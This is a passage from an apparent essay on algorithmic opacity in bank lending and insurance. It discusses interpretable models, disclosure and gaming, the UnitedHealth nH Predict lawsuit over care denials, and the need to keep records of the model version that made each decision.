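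She describes a small, colourful patch that researchers designed to fool programs that identify objects in pictures. When the patch is in a picture, the program reports a toaster, whatever else the picture shows. Nobody built this weakness into the programs on purpose, and it is not entirely clear why the patch works.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human scientists who classified the same pictures could not guarantee that they had used only the relevant features, since their minds are opaque too, yet it can be rational to trust them. This is a good answer if Koskinen requires a complete account of how a classification was made. It doesn't address her point that a colleague, unlike a program, can be blamed for carelessness.

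Koskinen is writing about science, where colleagues have to vouch for one another's results. A bank can divide the responsibility. An owner who lets her dog run loose in a playground must answer for a bite even if she doesn't know why it bit. Likewise, a manager can answer for using the network, the data and tests, the limit of 0.8 and correcting mistakes. She can't defend the rule the network learned, because she doesn't know what it is. If the bank can't say who approved the tests, the fault lies in its management, not in the complexity of networks.

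### Could the bank use a model that people can read?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain black boxes and use models that are interpretable from the start, such as short lists of rules or points. Babic and colleagues agree when such a model is available, but they note that one that performs as well can be hard to find, and that for images or free text there may not be one.

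Researchers disagree about how much accuracy, if any, a model loses by being readable. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) accept that there is a trade-off but say the loss may often be small.

Lending is a promising field for Rudin's proposal, because a loan file consists largely of facts that people can interpret directly, such as income and debts. A bank could test both kinds of model on 10,000 past loans with known outcomes. Suppose the network misjudges 900 of them and the formula 950. The 50 extra mistakes matter, but applicants can check the formula's sums and get some of its mistakes corrected, whereas many of the network's would go unnoticed. The test doesn't measure this advantage. If the formula made 500 extra mistakes, the bank would have a much stronger case for using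 the network.

The philosopher Scott Robbins objects that people who already know which considerations are acceptable don't need machine learning. Babic and colleagues answer that people can agree on the considerations without knowing how much each should count. A law school might consider only college grades and an admission test, and use a computer to find the best way to combine them. Similarly, a bank could restrict a model to facts it is willing to defend and let training set the points for each. Applicants could read the result, although they might still object to it, as they would to the formula with the red sports car.

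### When the owner could explain but won't

A readable formula doesn't help an applicant if the bank hides it. Cofone and Strandburg analyse such secrecy as a *principal-agent problem*, which arises when one party, the principal, depends on another, the agent, who has interests of its own. A homeowner who hires a builder has this problem, because only the builder knows what is behind the plaster. Cofone and Strandburg argue that public bodies, and to some degree private companies, act as agents of the public when they make important decisions about people. Secrecy can protect a good system or conceal a bad one, and the public can't tell which without the withheld information. They conclude that decision-makers should not decide for themselves what to disclose.

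Organisations often say that people would "game" a system if they knew how it worked. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only under four conditions. The system must use an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker wants to know, people must be able to change the feature it measures, the change must take little effort or money, and it must not make them more deserving. In the points formula, a higher income is hard to get and makes a loan safer, and nobody can speed up living at an address for six years. If the formula gave five points to anyone who applied before noon, people would apply in the morning and be no likelier to repay. Gaming would then be a real concern, but the bank should never have given points for the time of day.

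The other common defence is trade secrecy, which is meant to let inventors recover what they have spent before rivals copy them. Rivals can eventually buy most products and take them apart. They can't do this with a bank's decisions, because each applicant sees only her own. The secret may last far longer than the bank needs to recover its investment. If a government has paid a company to develop a system, the company has already recovered its costs.

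Cofone and Strandburg would begin with figures that reveal no secrets, such as how a system's mistakes are distributed. Suppose a network assesses 1,000 people in each of two towns and gets 100 wrong in each. In one town, it wrongly refuses 50 people and wrongly accepts 50. In the other, it wrongly refuses 90 and wrongly accepts 10. The error rate is 10% in both, but nearly twice as many people are wrongly refused in the second town. Under the proposal, a pattern like this would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the bank could rebut by justifying the difference. Applicants, auditors and the general public could receive different information.

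The proposal is harder to apply to lending, where wrongful refusals don't show up in the bank's records. A bank can publish its refusal rate for each town, but a higher rate in one town might reflect a real difference in risk.

### nH Predict

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth shows how much people can learn from such figures. It concerns Medicare Advantage, health insurance that private companies provide, mostly to older people, under a government programme. Cofone explains in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to forecast how long patients would need care after a hospital stay. The company called it a "care-support tool", but STAT, a health news site, found that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation within 1% of the forecast. On a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so staff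 who met the target had almost no say in how long rehabilitation lasted.

The estate of patient Gene B. Lokken and other plaintiffs sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Payerchin reported that month, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. According to the lawsuit, as Cofone describes it, patients won about nine in ten of their appeals against nH Predict denials, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. A Senate inquiry found that the company's rate of denying this kind of care more than doubled after it introduced the program. Cofone points out that nobody needed the program's code to produce these figures.

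The appeal results are strong grounds for an investigation, but they don't show how many of the denials were wrong. If patients appealed one in 500 denials and won 90% of those appeals, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 wins. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800 denials, and patients with the best cases may have been the most likely to appeal. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes social media posts that gave the program a "90% error rate", which the appeals can't establish. Doctors could get a much better estimate of the real error rate by reviewing 400 randomly chosen denials, which would usually give a figure within five percentage points of it.

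In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents including its policies, training materials, employee performance records and papers on its internal AI review board, but did not tell it to publish its code. The performance records may be more useful than the code. If managers penalised staff for departing from nH Predict's forecasts, staff could have followed those forecasts even if they understood perfectly how the tool worked.

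### Keeping the version that decided

Courts can only order the disclosure of documents that exist. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on American government agencies which found that people struggled to challenge automated decisions because the systems kept no record of how the decisions were made. Records also have to be intelligible. *Beyond transparency* gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its error messages were often cryptic, and nobody had properly trained the operators to respond to them.

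To reconstruct a refusal, a bank needs the applicant's data as it stood that day, the network's weights, the code that turned her form into numbers, any random settings and the limit in force at the time. If an officer took part, the bank also needs to know what he saw and whether he changed the result.

Retraining a bank's network can make an earlier refusal impossible to reconstruct. Suppose the bank refuses our applicant in March, retrains in April and receives her complaint in June. The engineer runs her file through the current network and gets 0.76, low enough for a loan. That doesn't prove the March refusal was a mistake, since the new version could be wrong. The engineer also can't use the new version to explain the refusal, because it may rely on different facts. The bank has to keep the March version for as long as customers can complain about decisions made with it. If the bank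 rents the network, it may never have had the weights, so its contract should require the supplier to keep them.

Nobody can save a copy of a loan officer as he was when he made a decision. The closest substitute is a note of his reasons, written at the time, before he knows whether anyone will complain.

Keeping records also puts personal data at risk of theft or misuse, so the bank should delete the records once they are no longer needed.

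The old version is also useful for checking repairs. Buijsman notes that engineers have few ways to correct a network other than training it further, and that changing its internal numbers directly can have unintended effects. After a repair, the bank could run 10,000 old applications through both versions. If 300 decisions change, someone should review all 300, including those where only the new version refuses the applicant. The bank should also look for earlier applicants harmed by the same fault, who in our example might be other people with common names.

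### Matching the remedy to the cause

Cofone suggests a different response to each of the three familiar sources of opacity: scrutinizing the excuse for secrecy, providing expert help when people lack training, and disclosing whatever is still possible when complexity prevents full disclosure. People can also lack the facts because an officer doesn't know his own motives, or because a bank has replaced the model that made the decision.

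| Why the facts are missing | What would help | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps them secret | Disclosure to the applicant, or to an auditor or court if the secret deserves protection | Anything the owner doesn't know either |
| The applicant lacks the training | An expert who works for her | Anything the experts can't work out |
| The network is too complex | A readable model, if it does nearly as well; otherwise tests, error figures and a person who decides the refusals | Why the network gave a particular output |
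| The officer doesn't know his own motives | Notes made at the time, test files and comparisons of many decisions | What moved him in a particular case |
| The bank has replaced the model | Stored versions and records | Whatever was unknown about the old version |

A remedy for one cause of opacity may do nothing about another. If the bank's points formula is secret, the bank doesn't need to buy software to explain it, because it could simply print the formula. The network's estimate for our applicant is still 0.82 after the bank has corrected her file, and nobody knows why. More disclosure won't help her, but an officer with the authority to read her file and lend her the money might.
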